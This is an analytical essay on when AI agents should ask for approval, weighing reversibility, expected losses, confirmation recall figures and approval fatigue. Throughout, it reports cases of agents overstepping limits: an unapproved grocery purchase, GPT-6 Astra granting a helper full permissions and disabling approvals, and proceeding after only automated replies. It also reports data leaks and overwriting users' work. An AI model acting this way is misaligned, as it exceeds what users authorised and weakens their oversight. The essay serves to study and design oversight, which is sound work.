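Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 prompts like those it expected from users, for tasks such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. According to OpenAI, someone could easily reverse eight of them within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other five as "to some degree, irreversible or possibly severe".

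| Mistake | Available undo | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| An email to the wrong recipient | At best a recall, usually only an apology | Whatever the recipient learned |
| Email labels removed in bulk, in two cases | Apply the labels again | The work of finding out which messages had them |
| A medication reminder with the wrong date | Change the date | A missed dose, if nobody notices in time |
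| The wrong item in a food delivery | Possibly a refund or a second order | The delay and the wasted food |

An ordinary edit can reverse three of the five mistakes. Under nominal reversibility, an agent could remove labels or set reminders without asking, and at most two of the mistakes would count as serious. If the restaurant gives refunds, only the email would. OpenAI's count makes sense only under the practical standard, which includes what happens after the edit.

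The labels are hard to restore for the same reason as the shop owner's "Warranty claims" and "Returns" labels. A policy that covered only purchases, messages and deleted items might miss both cases, because the agent would not have bought anything, or sent or deleted any messages.

A medication reminder set for the wrong date becomes harder to repair as time passes. Changing the date the day before the dose is due takes a few seconds and fixes everything. A week later, the same edit takes just as long but only corrects the calendar and can't undo a missed dose. Labeling the mistake "reversible" would be misleading by then, even though it was accurate at first.

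Five errors in 100 prompts is consistent with a true error rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The model is nearly two years old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current agents. But the types of mistake it made are still useful for testing a rule, because Gmail labels and calendar reminders work much as they did then.

The error rate does help explain why Operator asked as much as it did. In one of the card's examples, it stops before deleting all the emails under a Gmail label, although Gmail keeps deleted messages for 30 days. With the earlier figures for moving a file to the trash, an average mistake costs €7.75 and a question costs €0.50. If 13% of such deletions were mistakes and the user caught 80% of them, asking would be worth

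0.8 × 0.13 × 7.75 ≈ 0.81

or €0.81, so the question would pay for itself. At an error rate of 2%, it would be worth only €0.12. A policy written for an unreliable agent can therefore become too cautious as the agent improves, even if the undo stays the same.

### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI measures its confirmation policies by *recall*, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asks for it. With its safeguards in place, Operator had an average recall of 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. An addendum (OpenAI, 2025) reports 94% on the same test for a version based on the newer o3 model, and 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the results for Operator's successor, released in July 2025.

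| Agent or model | Date of card | General recall | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first version | January 2025 | 92% | Not given separately |
| Operator, o3 version | May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% |

The general figure hardly changed in 18 months, but the tests were not identical, so differences of one or two points between these models mean little. When OpenAI retested both versions of Operator for the ChatGPT agent card, they scored 90.8% and 92.1%, down from 92% and 94%. The card also says that ChatGPT agent's 91.0% understates how often it asked, because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures.

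The three agents with a separate figure for financial transactions all asked more reliably before those than before actions in general. ChatGPT agent also asked before 99.9% of high-stakes communications and before every change to editing permissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 99% of high-stakes communications. This pattern is sensible if the remaining misses are mostly minor, but a general category can include actions that are hard to undo, such as removing labels.

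An agent with a perfect test score may still sometimes fail to ask for confirmation. Operator's test has 607 tasks, or about 30 per category on average. If 30 of them were financial transactions and the agent asked every time, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Observing it over hundreds of purchases would show much more about its reliability.

In at least one case of ordinary use, Operator failed to ask for confirmation and placed a $31.43 grocery order that its user had not approved. OpenAI's policy adequately covered this case by requiring Operator to ask before any purchase, but Operator did not follow it. The sum is small, but groceries are harder to return than shoes, and the user could easily lose most of the money.

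OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This seems optimistic for an agent that asked 92% of the time. If mistakes were spread evenly across the tasks, users would have to stop 98% of the mistakes they were asked about:

0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.98

If they stopped 80%, as in the shoe example, the reduction would be only 74%. The true figure could be higher if Operator asked most reliably about the worst mistakes. But people missed most of the hidden defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, which suggests that asking a question does not always prevent a mistake.

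Recall also doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, though it would soon cause approval fatigue. Since OpenAI decides which test cases require a question, the score measures how well the agent follows OpenAI's policy, not whether the policy covers the right actions.

### Purchases, disclosures and lost work

OpenAI set rules for when GPT-6 Astra should ask, and also tested what the agent did. The tests simulated workplace programs for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous, the permissions complicated and some of the resources easy to confuse, but every task could be finished safely. OpenAI tested each model both with and without the default confirmation policy.

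| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

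The policy seems to be least effective against data leaks. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths but reduced the model's data leaks by less than two-fifths, and GPT-6 Astra leaked data about as often with the policy as without it. One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious last step, placing the order, where an agent can stop, while a leak can happen during a task the user did ask for, such as when an agent pastes a customer's phone number into a report for a supplier.

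GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.4% and its 98% recall on financial transactions two months earlier come from tests that measure different things. The later test deliberately creates situations in which an agent could misjudge what the user has approved, so its percentages are not estimates for everyday use. They are more relevant to an owner who gives vague instructions and has several similar accounts than to one who orders a single part by its number.

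Users can still lose work despite the zeros for destructive actions. In a separate test for GPT-5.6, OpenAI placed a user's changes and data in the agent's way to see whether it would overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5 and 0.73 for Luna, the smallest model in the new family. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored only 0.44.

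OpenAI previously added cautious instructions to its models' prompts to prevent overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to avoid overwriting even without those instructions, so that they could work more independently. An agent that overwrites a colleague's paragraph while saving its own changes may not recognize this as a deletion, so a policy that requires approval for deletions might never apply.

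OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks to see how GPT-6 Astra would have handled them. A monitoring program flagged 34 cases of serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI defines serious misbehavior as something a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The definition does not depend on whether the data can be recovered.

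In one of the flagged cases, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour to repair failing code checks and merge the changes when certain conditions were met. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and then started the helper. Anyone with access could turn approval back on in a moment, but that would not undo anything the helper had already done without asking. This case supports Waghmare and Sufi's policy of asking every time an agent changes access rights.

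An agent may also ask and then proceed without a proper answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model often tried to ask the user for permission to perform certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, it recognized in its reasoning that the messages were automated. Recall alone would not reveal this problem, because the agent did ask.

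#### Agents that keep working

An agent that works continuously also has to remember which permission belongs to which task. OpenAI gave dots a first task, several related ones and then a final task, often changing what was allowed without saying so. A moderate violation occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe, but some involved carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, which could disclose it if different people see the results.

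Dots did better when told explicitly that their permissions had changed, respecting all 17 such changes in another test. For the repair shop, this suggests that telling the agent "don't contact suppliers without asking me from now on" is safer than expecting it to infer the new rule from last week's complaint.

Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that OpenAI held back another model in September because the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

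### What Claude Code stops for

Anthropic has published figures on how people use agents in practice. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company had Claude classify the reasons for pauses and interruptions in Claude Code, using half a million completed turns and half a million interruptions by users. These were the most common reasons why Claude stopped:

| Reason | Share |
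|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only about one stop in nine was an approval pause in the usual sense. Many of the others were questions about what the user wanted, which can prevent an irreversible mistake well before the final action. An agent that asks "which supplier?" at the start may keep the user from later approving an email to the wrong one. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

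Users also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

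Supervising an agent by watching it and stepping in when it makes a mistake depends on practical reversibility. A programmer who sees Claude Code changing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, usually before anyone else has used the new one. A shop owner who sees that an agent has sent a supplier the wrong email can stop it from sending another, but the supplier already has the first. The experience of programmers is therefore weak evidence that people can supervise purchases and messages in the same way.

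### How many actions are irreversible

In the same study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual commands that agents give to other software, from customers using its models through the API. Claude judged that only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000 calls, were irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

This makes approval look cheap, since an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt its user once in every 125 calls. But the figure depends heavily on what counts. An email to a customer is irreversible because nobody can take it back after delivery. An order that the buyer can cancel for a fee, or an edit that someone can reverse only by discarding a colleague's work, might well count as reversible. Suppose just one in twenty of the remaining calls left a significant residue of this kind. The share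 that failed the practical standard would then be

0.8 + 0.05 × 99.2 ≈ 5.8

or 5.8%, about seven times as high. The one in twenty is only an illustration, but such a change is plausible, since Sufi's review moved nearly every restorable tool to a class that was harder to undo.

Classification errors also matter more when the category is rare. If Claude wrongly labeled 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up more than 60% of the calls it flagged as irreversible. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, their true share would be higher than measured. Claude could judge only from the context of each call, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. Some of the actions may also have been simulated, so an email labeled irreversible might never have reached anyone.

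Programming also accounted for nearly half of all calls in the sample. A coding agent may read and edit files dozens of times before it does anything that another person can see. An agent that handles a shop's orders and correspondence probably does so much sooner, so its share of irreversible actions could be far above 0.8% under the same definition.

Finally, a share of calls is different from a share of tasks. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one:

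1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the figure lower. But when an agent makes 99 calls to compare compressors and one to email the supplier, its owner still has to decide whether it should stop before sending the email, even though only 1% of its calls are irreversible.

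## Choosing the rule for when an agent should pause

The shop owner has to decide in advance when the agent should pause, because deciding case by case would make it pause every time. The owner could choose from four simple rules.

Under the *undo rule*, the agent pauses only when an action can't be undone. This is the easiest rule to automate, because someone can classify the available actions once, without estimating error rates or the harm a mistake would do. *Magentic-UI* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's experimental web agent, describes a version of it. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file but not before scrolling a page. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

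Under the *residue rule*, the agent pauses when the harm a mistake would leave after any undo is large compared with the burden of asking. This is the pause test from the section on estimating losses. Its advantage is that it accounts for the size of the harm, so the agent can send a thank-you note without asking but pauses before sending a price quote.

The *outside-effects rule* requires an agent to pause before doing anything that affects other people or outside systems. Owners can usually repair their own files, but they can't control what others know or do. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that an agent's software save a copy of whatever it is about to overwrite or delete. These copies can't undo sent emails or published messages, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. Kai, an engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, already works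 this way. He lets Claude Code do all his coding without approvals but checks its work himself when it reviews other people's code for him.

Under the *preset rule*, the user sets budgets and categories beforehand, such as "spend up to €150 without asking" or "never delete anything permanently". This rule reflects what the user cares about and lets them decide when they have time to think. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that users could set these limits themselves or the agent could learn them from what the user usually approves.

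### Three meanings of "irreversible"

The undo rule gives different results depending on what counts as irreversible. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the runtime (the software that runs the agent) cannot reverse it alone. This includes sending an email or posting to a public channel. Zhai and colleagues call an action irreversible only if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, so an ordinary email does not qualify.

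| Action | Can the agent's software restore the earlier state alone? | Is there an affordable compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Email | No | Yes, a correction |
| Returnable purchase | No, the seller has to take it back | Yes, a return |
| Non-refundable booking | No | No |
| File moved to the trash | Yes | Not needed |
| Public post | No | Usually, a correction |
| Calendar invitation | No | Yes, a cancellation |

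Five of the six actions are irreversible by the first definition and only one by the second. Metere is concerned with security and wants to know what the software can guarantee, while Zhai and colleagues want to know whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes their mind. The trashed file is a less clear case than it appears in the table, because Metere's scheme treats a change to a remote file as irreversible if the software cannot save a copy first.

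*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues for describing an undo by its consequences. It recommends that an agent pause in three cases: before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the user. Under this approach, an email about a meeting time and one containing a diagnosis need different treatment, although the agent sends both with the same command.

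The model that reviews Claude Code's actions works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it judges an action's real-world impact and not just the text of the command. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the reviewing model considers what the program would do. This approach is harder to get around than a list of forbidden commands, but it lacks the undo rule's main advantage because a person or a model has to judge each case.

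### Six actions under the four rules

Suppose the owner's preset rule allows purchases up to €150, emails to existing suppliers, calendar invitations, and moving files to the trash, but requires approval for public posts. For the residue rule, the earlier figures still apply: a 5% chance of a mistake, a user who catches 80% of mistakes, and a cost of €0.50 for each question. A pause is then worthwhile if the average mistake costs more than €12.50:

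0.50 / (0.8 × 0.05) = 12.50

The amounts in the table are the average cost of a mistake, allowing for the chance that someone undoes it.

| Action | Undo rule | Residue rule | Outside-effects rule | Preset rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a supplier | Act | Pause (€40) | Pause | Act |
| Returnable shoes for €120 | Act | Pause (€37) | Pause | Act |
| Non-refundable room for €120 | Pause, unless a cancel button counts as an undo | Pause (€120) | Pause | Act |
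| File moved to the trash | Act | Act (€8) | Pause only if others use the file | Act |
| Public notice | Act | Pause (€64) | Pause | Pause |
| Invitation to twelve people | Act | Pause (€17) | Pause | Act |

The undo rule does badly here. It lets the agent post the notice without pausing because the notice has a delete button, even though a mistake there would be the second worst in the table. Metere's definition would fix this, but the agent would then pause before almost every action except trashing the file.

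The preset rule fails on the hotel room because it limits the price, and the room costs the same as the shoes. A limit on what the owner could lose would separate the two. If the owner allowed purchases that could be undone for at most €50, the agent could order the shoes, which cost €18 to return, but would have to ask before booking the room.

The residue and outside-effects rules agree on all six actions, unless colleagues use the trashed file, but they differ on others. The agent can send a routine thank-you note without asking under the residue rule, but not under the outside-effects rule. The residue rule would require the agent to ask before permanently deleting the owner's only copy of their private accounts. The outside-effects rule would allow the deletion because it affects nobody else, even though the loss could be worse than any in the table.

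### Why the rule needs a threshold

No action is practically reversible in the strict sense of returning everyone to exactly where they were. Even restoring a file takes a few seconds that can't be recovered, so an agent held to this standard would ask before every action.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) discusses the same problem in environmental law. Because time runs in one direction, every loss is irreversible in some sense, including an afternoon someone spent playing tennis instead of working. Sunstein therefore treats reversibility as a matter of degree and asks what it would cost to reverse an effect. Permanence alone also does not justify precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but few people would go to great lengths to prevent it.

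The €12.50 threshold determines when an agent should pause, and it should be updated as the agent changes. If the chance of a mistake fell from 5% to 1%, the threshold would rise to €62.50, and only the hotel room and the public notice would still need a pause.

### How often the agent would ask

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many approval requests different rules would produce by replaying 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. They counted how many of the 8,761 calls in those runs would have required approval under each rule.

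| When the agent asks | Requests | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 0.90 |
| Before any change, but not before reading (the read/write rule) | 1,895 | 1.57 |
| According to reversibility class | 1,904 | 1.57 |

In the replay, the reversibility rule required nine more requests to the user than the much cruder read/write rule, even though it lets the agent make easily restored changes without asking. This was partly because it treated a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read any data. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the total fell to 1,891, only four fewer than under the read/write rule.

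The tasks probably explain most of this. Many simulate customer service, where a change is typically a booking, an order or a refund, and hardly any of these can be undone exactly. The researchers also gave the agent no budget for actions it could compensate for, so it had to ask about every order the buyer could cancel for a small fee. An agent that mainly edits private files with a version history could make many more changes without asking.

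The reversibility rule did better on attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. The reversibility rule would have required approval for all 29, compared with 18 under the read/write rule and nine under the high-severity rule. But its whole advantage over the read/write rule came from treating web visits as possible leaks, without which it would also have required approval for only 18.

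These figures are a rough guide to how often each rule would interrupt someone. They do not measure whether users would have read the requests, refused the right ones or prevented any harm, because the requests were projected and nobody answered them. The replay also kept counting after each request, although a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next. All the recordings come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and a newer agent might complete the same tasks with different calls.

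### What people do with approval requests

Metere argues that requiring approval for every irreversible call is "operationally untenable", because busy people end up approving everything. Figures from Claude Code seem to support this. Anthropic's earlier article reports that users accepted 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

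However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, which is more revealing. This suggests that they object when they stop to read, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

In the same article, Anthropic reports an experiment that provides much better evidence. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with review by a model. Neither point explains why testers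 refused less often later in a session.

The table of six actions assumes that users catch 16 of every 20 mistakes when asked. At the testers' late-session rate, users would catch one of every 20. At the replay's average of 1.57 requests per run, an agent would reach 50 requests after about 32 tasks. If fatigue builds up across tasks as it did within the testers' sessions, a busy agent's user could stop paying close attention to requests within a day or two.

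The information in an approval request also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

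With a conventional approval request, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. When the request repeated the user's original instruction and explained what the agent's steps added up to, they approved 24.2%. They also took longer, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16, and approved somewhat fewer of the legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since a simple log of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The remaining difference between the log and the explanation could be due to chance.

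This exposes a weakness in all four rules, which apply to each action separately. The outside-effects rule would make the agent pause before emailing the auditor, but the pause would achieve little unless the owner could see where the file came from. The agent should ask less often and explain the consequences when it does.

An owner can also check whether the pauses work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate. It recommends occasionally giving reviewers an incorrect proposal to see whether they notice, with the action blocked so that approving it does no harm.

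### Limits that users set in advance

The preset rule should reduce fatigue, because the agent doesn't need to ask a user who has already decided. But in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software, most users put off the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

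The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but saved little or no time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. They also blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved everything individually. Participants had approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

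| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Posting publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| Buying a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently deleting an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the people who approved more received fewer requests. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel the agent was already under control. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because participants who chose "never" for a category did not see those requests, so they don't appear in the last column. Since nothing in the simulation was real, participants may also have approved purchases they would have refused with their own money.

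A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions without interfering with anything the user wanted, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They could not have known beforehand how the rule would turn out, and permanently banning a whole category is a large commitment. Sunstein notes that people sometimes benefit from giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he sailed past the Sirens, but they need a clear idea of the danger ahead.

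A preset rule can fail by settling too few cases, but Claude Code's users often make the opposite mistake and permit too much. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

Letting the agent learn the rules from past approvals is risky for a related reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. An agent that learned from these clicks would treat approvals given out of fatigue as real preferences. Yan suggests that the system propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. For the shop, "email our three regular suppliers about orders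 under €100" would be much easier to judge than "send messages".

### Small losses and people who never agreed

A loss too small to justify a question can become substantial when an agent acts thousands of times. If it moves 1,000 files to the trash, the earlier figures imply about 50 mistakes costing an average of €7.75 each, or €387.50 in total. Asking about every file would cost €500 of the owner's time and prevent at most €310 of the loss. Asking once about the whole list is far better. If the owner spends ten minutes checking it, the question costs €5, which is less than the average loss from one mistake. The owner may well spot many mistakes at once, because mistakes in a batch often have the same cause, such as the agent taking "old files" to mean any file that nobody has opened this year.

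The residue rule should therefore apply to batches and running totals as well as single actions. An agent could add up its expected losses over the day and pause to ask when the total reaches a set amount, even if no single action came close to the threshold.

People who never agreed to bear any loss can still object to a running total. An owner who ignores the guests' time can still avoid the pause before the calendar invitation. The outside-effects rule prevents this, but the agent still asks only the owner, whose approval is not the guests' consent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* makes the same point about authority: access to a shared calendar does not give someone the right to cancel another person's meeting.

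An agent should not have to pause before sending ordinary invitations to an ordinary number of people. People inconvenience each other slightly all the time, and nobody asks twelve colleagues for permission to invite them to a meeting. An agent held to a higher standard than its owner would be of little use. But the effort of writing to people normally limits how many of them one person can bother, and an agent can contact 500 people in a minute. The owner should therefore value other people's time as highly as their own and limit how many outsiders the agent may contact before it has to ask.

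### Harms that money cannot replace

Some harms arguably don't belong in the calculation. Sunstein distinguishes two things people mean when they call a loss irreversible. In the first sense, a decision removes options that someone might want later, when they know more. Sunstein's main example is climate change. In the second, people lose something distinctive that money cannot replace, and the main example is the extinction of a species.

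The non-refundable hotel room is irreversible only in the first sense. The user can no longer choose another hotel without paying twice, but €120 would make up for the loss, so the residue rule handles it well. Disclosing a colleague's diagnosis and erasing the only recording of a parent who has died are irreversible in the second sense. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a remedy for a loss may not be enough, and that outsiders may never know whether it was. This is a good reason not to let an agent's owner put a price on the colleague's privacy.

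Sunstein also warns against treating such things as infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions to protect their children, but not every possible one. Similarly, an agent can't pause at every slight chance of disclosing something private, because almost any email might do so. Bypassing the loss estimate should mean that the agent asks whenever it has good reason to think an action would cause this kind of harm, however small the estimated loss.

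The list of such actions can be short. It should include giving someone sensitive information about another person, permanently destroying the only copy of something personal or of someone else's work, and reporting a person to the authorities. The last item would have required approval for the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Most agents would rarely do any of these things, so the list would add few approval requests.

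The list also needs an exception for cases where waiting would cause the same kind of harm. Sunstein recounts how some American appeals courts, when deciding on injunctions, presumed that environmental damage was irreparable. They would normally halt a project, but not if halting it would itself do irreparable damage, for example by closing a logging road that crews needed to remove diseased trees. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told courts to weigh the harms on both sides. If the repair shop's agent notices a customer's home address on the shop's public page, it should hide the page immediately and then tell the owner. More people could read the address while the agent waited for an answer, and the owner can easily make the page visible again.

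## Keeping an action reversible and undoing it in time

An agent can pause less often by making its mistakes cheaper to undo. If the average mistake in some kind of action costs the shop owner less than the €12.50 threshold, the agent no longer needs to ask before taking that kind of action. Most of what makes a mistake cheaper to undo is done before the agent acts.

### Preparing the action

The simplest way to keep an action reversible is to do everything except the last step. An agent can leave an email as a draft, fill a shopping cart without checking out, or write a notice without publishing it. Discarding the work then restores the earlier state, and the owner can review ten drafts in one sitting instead of answering ten separate requests. Leaving a draft unattended can cause harm, since a customer who never gets a reply may be worse off than one who gets a clumsy reply. A full cart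 also usually doesn't reserve the stock or the price. Drafts need to be private, because colleagues may act on text in a shared document before the owner has approved it.

The sequence of steps matters too. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for several agents working on the same data. The system tags tools that send external mail or make payments as unrecoverable, and refuses to run them until every agent ahead in the sequence has finished. A single agent can work similarly. If the shop's agent compares suppliers, checks the part number and drafts the email before it orders anything, an error it finds along the way wastes only working time. The owner can then approve the order and the email together.

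For bookings, the agent can often pay more for the right to cancel. Suppose a hotel offers the €120 non-refundable room for €140 with free cancellation. Let *q* be the chance that the user will want to cancel and *d* the chance that someone does so in time. The refundable room costs 140 × (1 − *q*·*d*) on average, which is less than €120 when

q·d > 20 / 140 ≈ 0.14

If the only reason to cancel is the agent's 5% error rate, the refundable room is a poor buy. The user would pay €20 extra to avoid an average loss of at most €6, while a €0.50 question would stop most of the same mistakes. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the organizers call off the conference before the cancellation deadline. The chance of wanting to cancel is then

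1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24

If *d* is 0.9, the refundable room costs about €110 on average, €10 less than the non-refundable one. Asking the user can catch the agent's mistakes but not a later change in the user's plans. The refundable rate protects against both if someone remembers to cancel before the deadline; otherwise, the user has paid €20 for nothing.

For files and databases, the agent's software can save a copy before making a change. *CoAgent* divides each tool into one part that saves what an undo will need, a second that makes the change, and a third that can reverse it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and contents, because they can't be reconstructed afterwards. The system deletes this saved material once the agent's session is final. That makes sense for handling conflicts between agents, but an owner who checks the next morning would have no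 saved copy to restore.

Saved copies don't cover effects on outside services, as *Parallax* concedes. The copies also take up storage, and a copy of a confidential file is one more file to protect. Saved copies are still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded offered any way to roll back.

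Saving copies may do little to reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, simulating an agent that could skip a request if it had saved a private copy of the file. Of the 59 times an agent added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for skipping the request, and all 15 files could be restored exactly. But only one of the 15 was in an ordinary run, so requests in ordinary runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903. The other 14 were in runs where someone had planted malicious instructions, and an owner might most want to be asked in those runs. An agent that mainly edits private files would be able to skip more requests.

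### Delaying the action

Scheduling a message for later gives the owner far more time than any undo-send setting. An owner who checks on the agent every hour is certain to have a chance to stop an email that waits for an hour. Suppose ten emails are waiting and the owner skims them in two minutes. At €30 an hour, this costs €0.10 for each email. Even if skimming catches only 20% of mistakes, with the earlier 5% error rate and €40 loss it saves

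0.2 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.40

or €0.40 for each email. The delay is therefore worthwhile unless it costs more than €0.30 in lost opportunities, as it would if a customer were waiting at the counter for an answer.

If the owner is ill, a delayed email still goes out, but an action paused for approval doesn't happen. Under *Parallax*'s default settings, an unanswered request counts as a refusal after 300 seconds. An owner who only looked once an hour would see about one in 12 requests in time. *Parallax* sends each request to every connected channel at once, which helps if one of them is the owner's phone. Refusing by default is a sound defense against an attacker, but in everyday work a request should stay open for as long as the action would still be useful.

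An hour's delay suits the shop's routine replies to suppliers, because a small mistake is better than no reply. The public notice should wait for approval, because announcing the wrong closing day is worse than announcing nothing for a few hours.

### Wording the request

When the agent does have to ask, the request should contain what the owner needs to judge the action and to undo it later. A poor request for the hotel room might read:

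> The agent wants to click "Complete booking". Allow?

The owner can only guess what this will do. A better request would be:

> Book the Station Hotel for one night, Tuesday 9 March 2027, for €140? You asked for a room for the trade conference, which its website lists for Wednesday 10 March. You can cancel free of charge until 18:00 on Sunday 7 March, hotel time. After that, the hotel keeps the full €140. The non-refundable rate is €120. The hotel will email you a confirmation, and the booking will appear in the calendar you share with Marta. If you do not answer by 17:00 today, the agent will not book the room.

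From the two dates in the first paragraph, the owner would notice if the booking was for last year's conference. From the cancellation terms, they can judge how carefully to check now and choose between the two rates. The line about the calendar matters if the trip is a surprise for Marta, or if she would start arranging cover for the shop as soon as she saw it.

The longer request takes longer to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the more informative version added about 17 seconds, which would cost the owner about €0.14. If that time helped the owner catch just one more mistake in ten on a non-refundable €120 booking, they would save

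0.1 × 0.05 × 120 = 0.60

or €0.60. For a €5 purchase the same improvement would save less than €0.03, so a single line with the item and the price is enough.

Detail also makes a mistaken request more convincing. If the agent misreads the cancellation terms, the owner will approve a refundable booking and get a non-refundable one. The software should therefore copy the price and the deadline from the booking page, and the agent should treat the room as non-refundable if it can't find the terms. The approval should cover only what the request described. If the price has risen to €170 by the time the owner answers, the agent needs to ask again.

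### Watching the undo window

After the booking, the software that runs the agent should store the Sunday 18:00 deadline and send the owner a reminder, because the owner will probably forget and the agent may have finished its session days earlier. The reminder is most useful when the owner knows more than they did at the time of booking and still has time to act, so Saturday morning would be better than ten minutes before the deadline.

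The agent's report should include the same deadline and state whether the agent has checked the result or only clicked the button. TaskVM, the system that *Task-State Governance* proposes, uses a separate model to check a fresh screenshot before marking a task complete. This catches a booking that never went through, but it can't confirm anything the screenshot doesn't show. *Task-State Governance* gives the example of an airline's page that shows a changed date although the airline may not have processed the refund. After cancelling a ticket, the agent should keep the task open until the money arrives.

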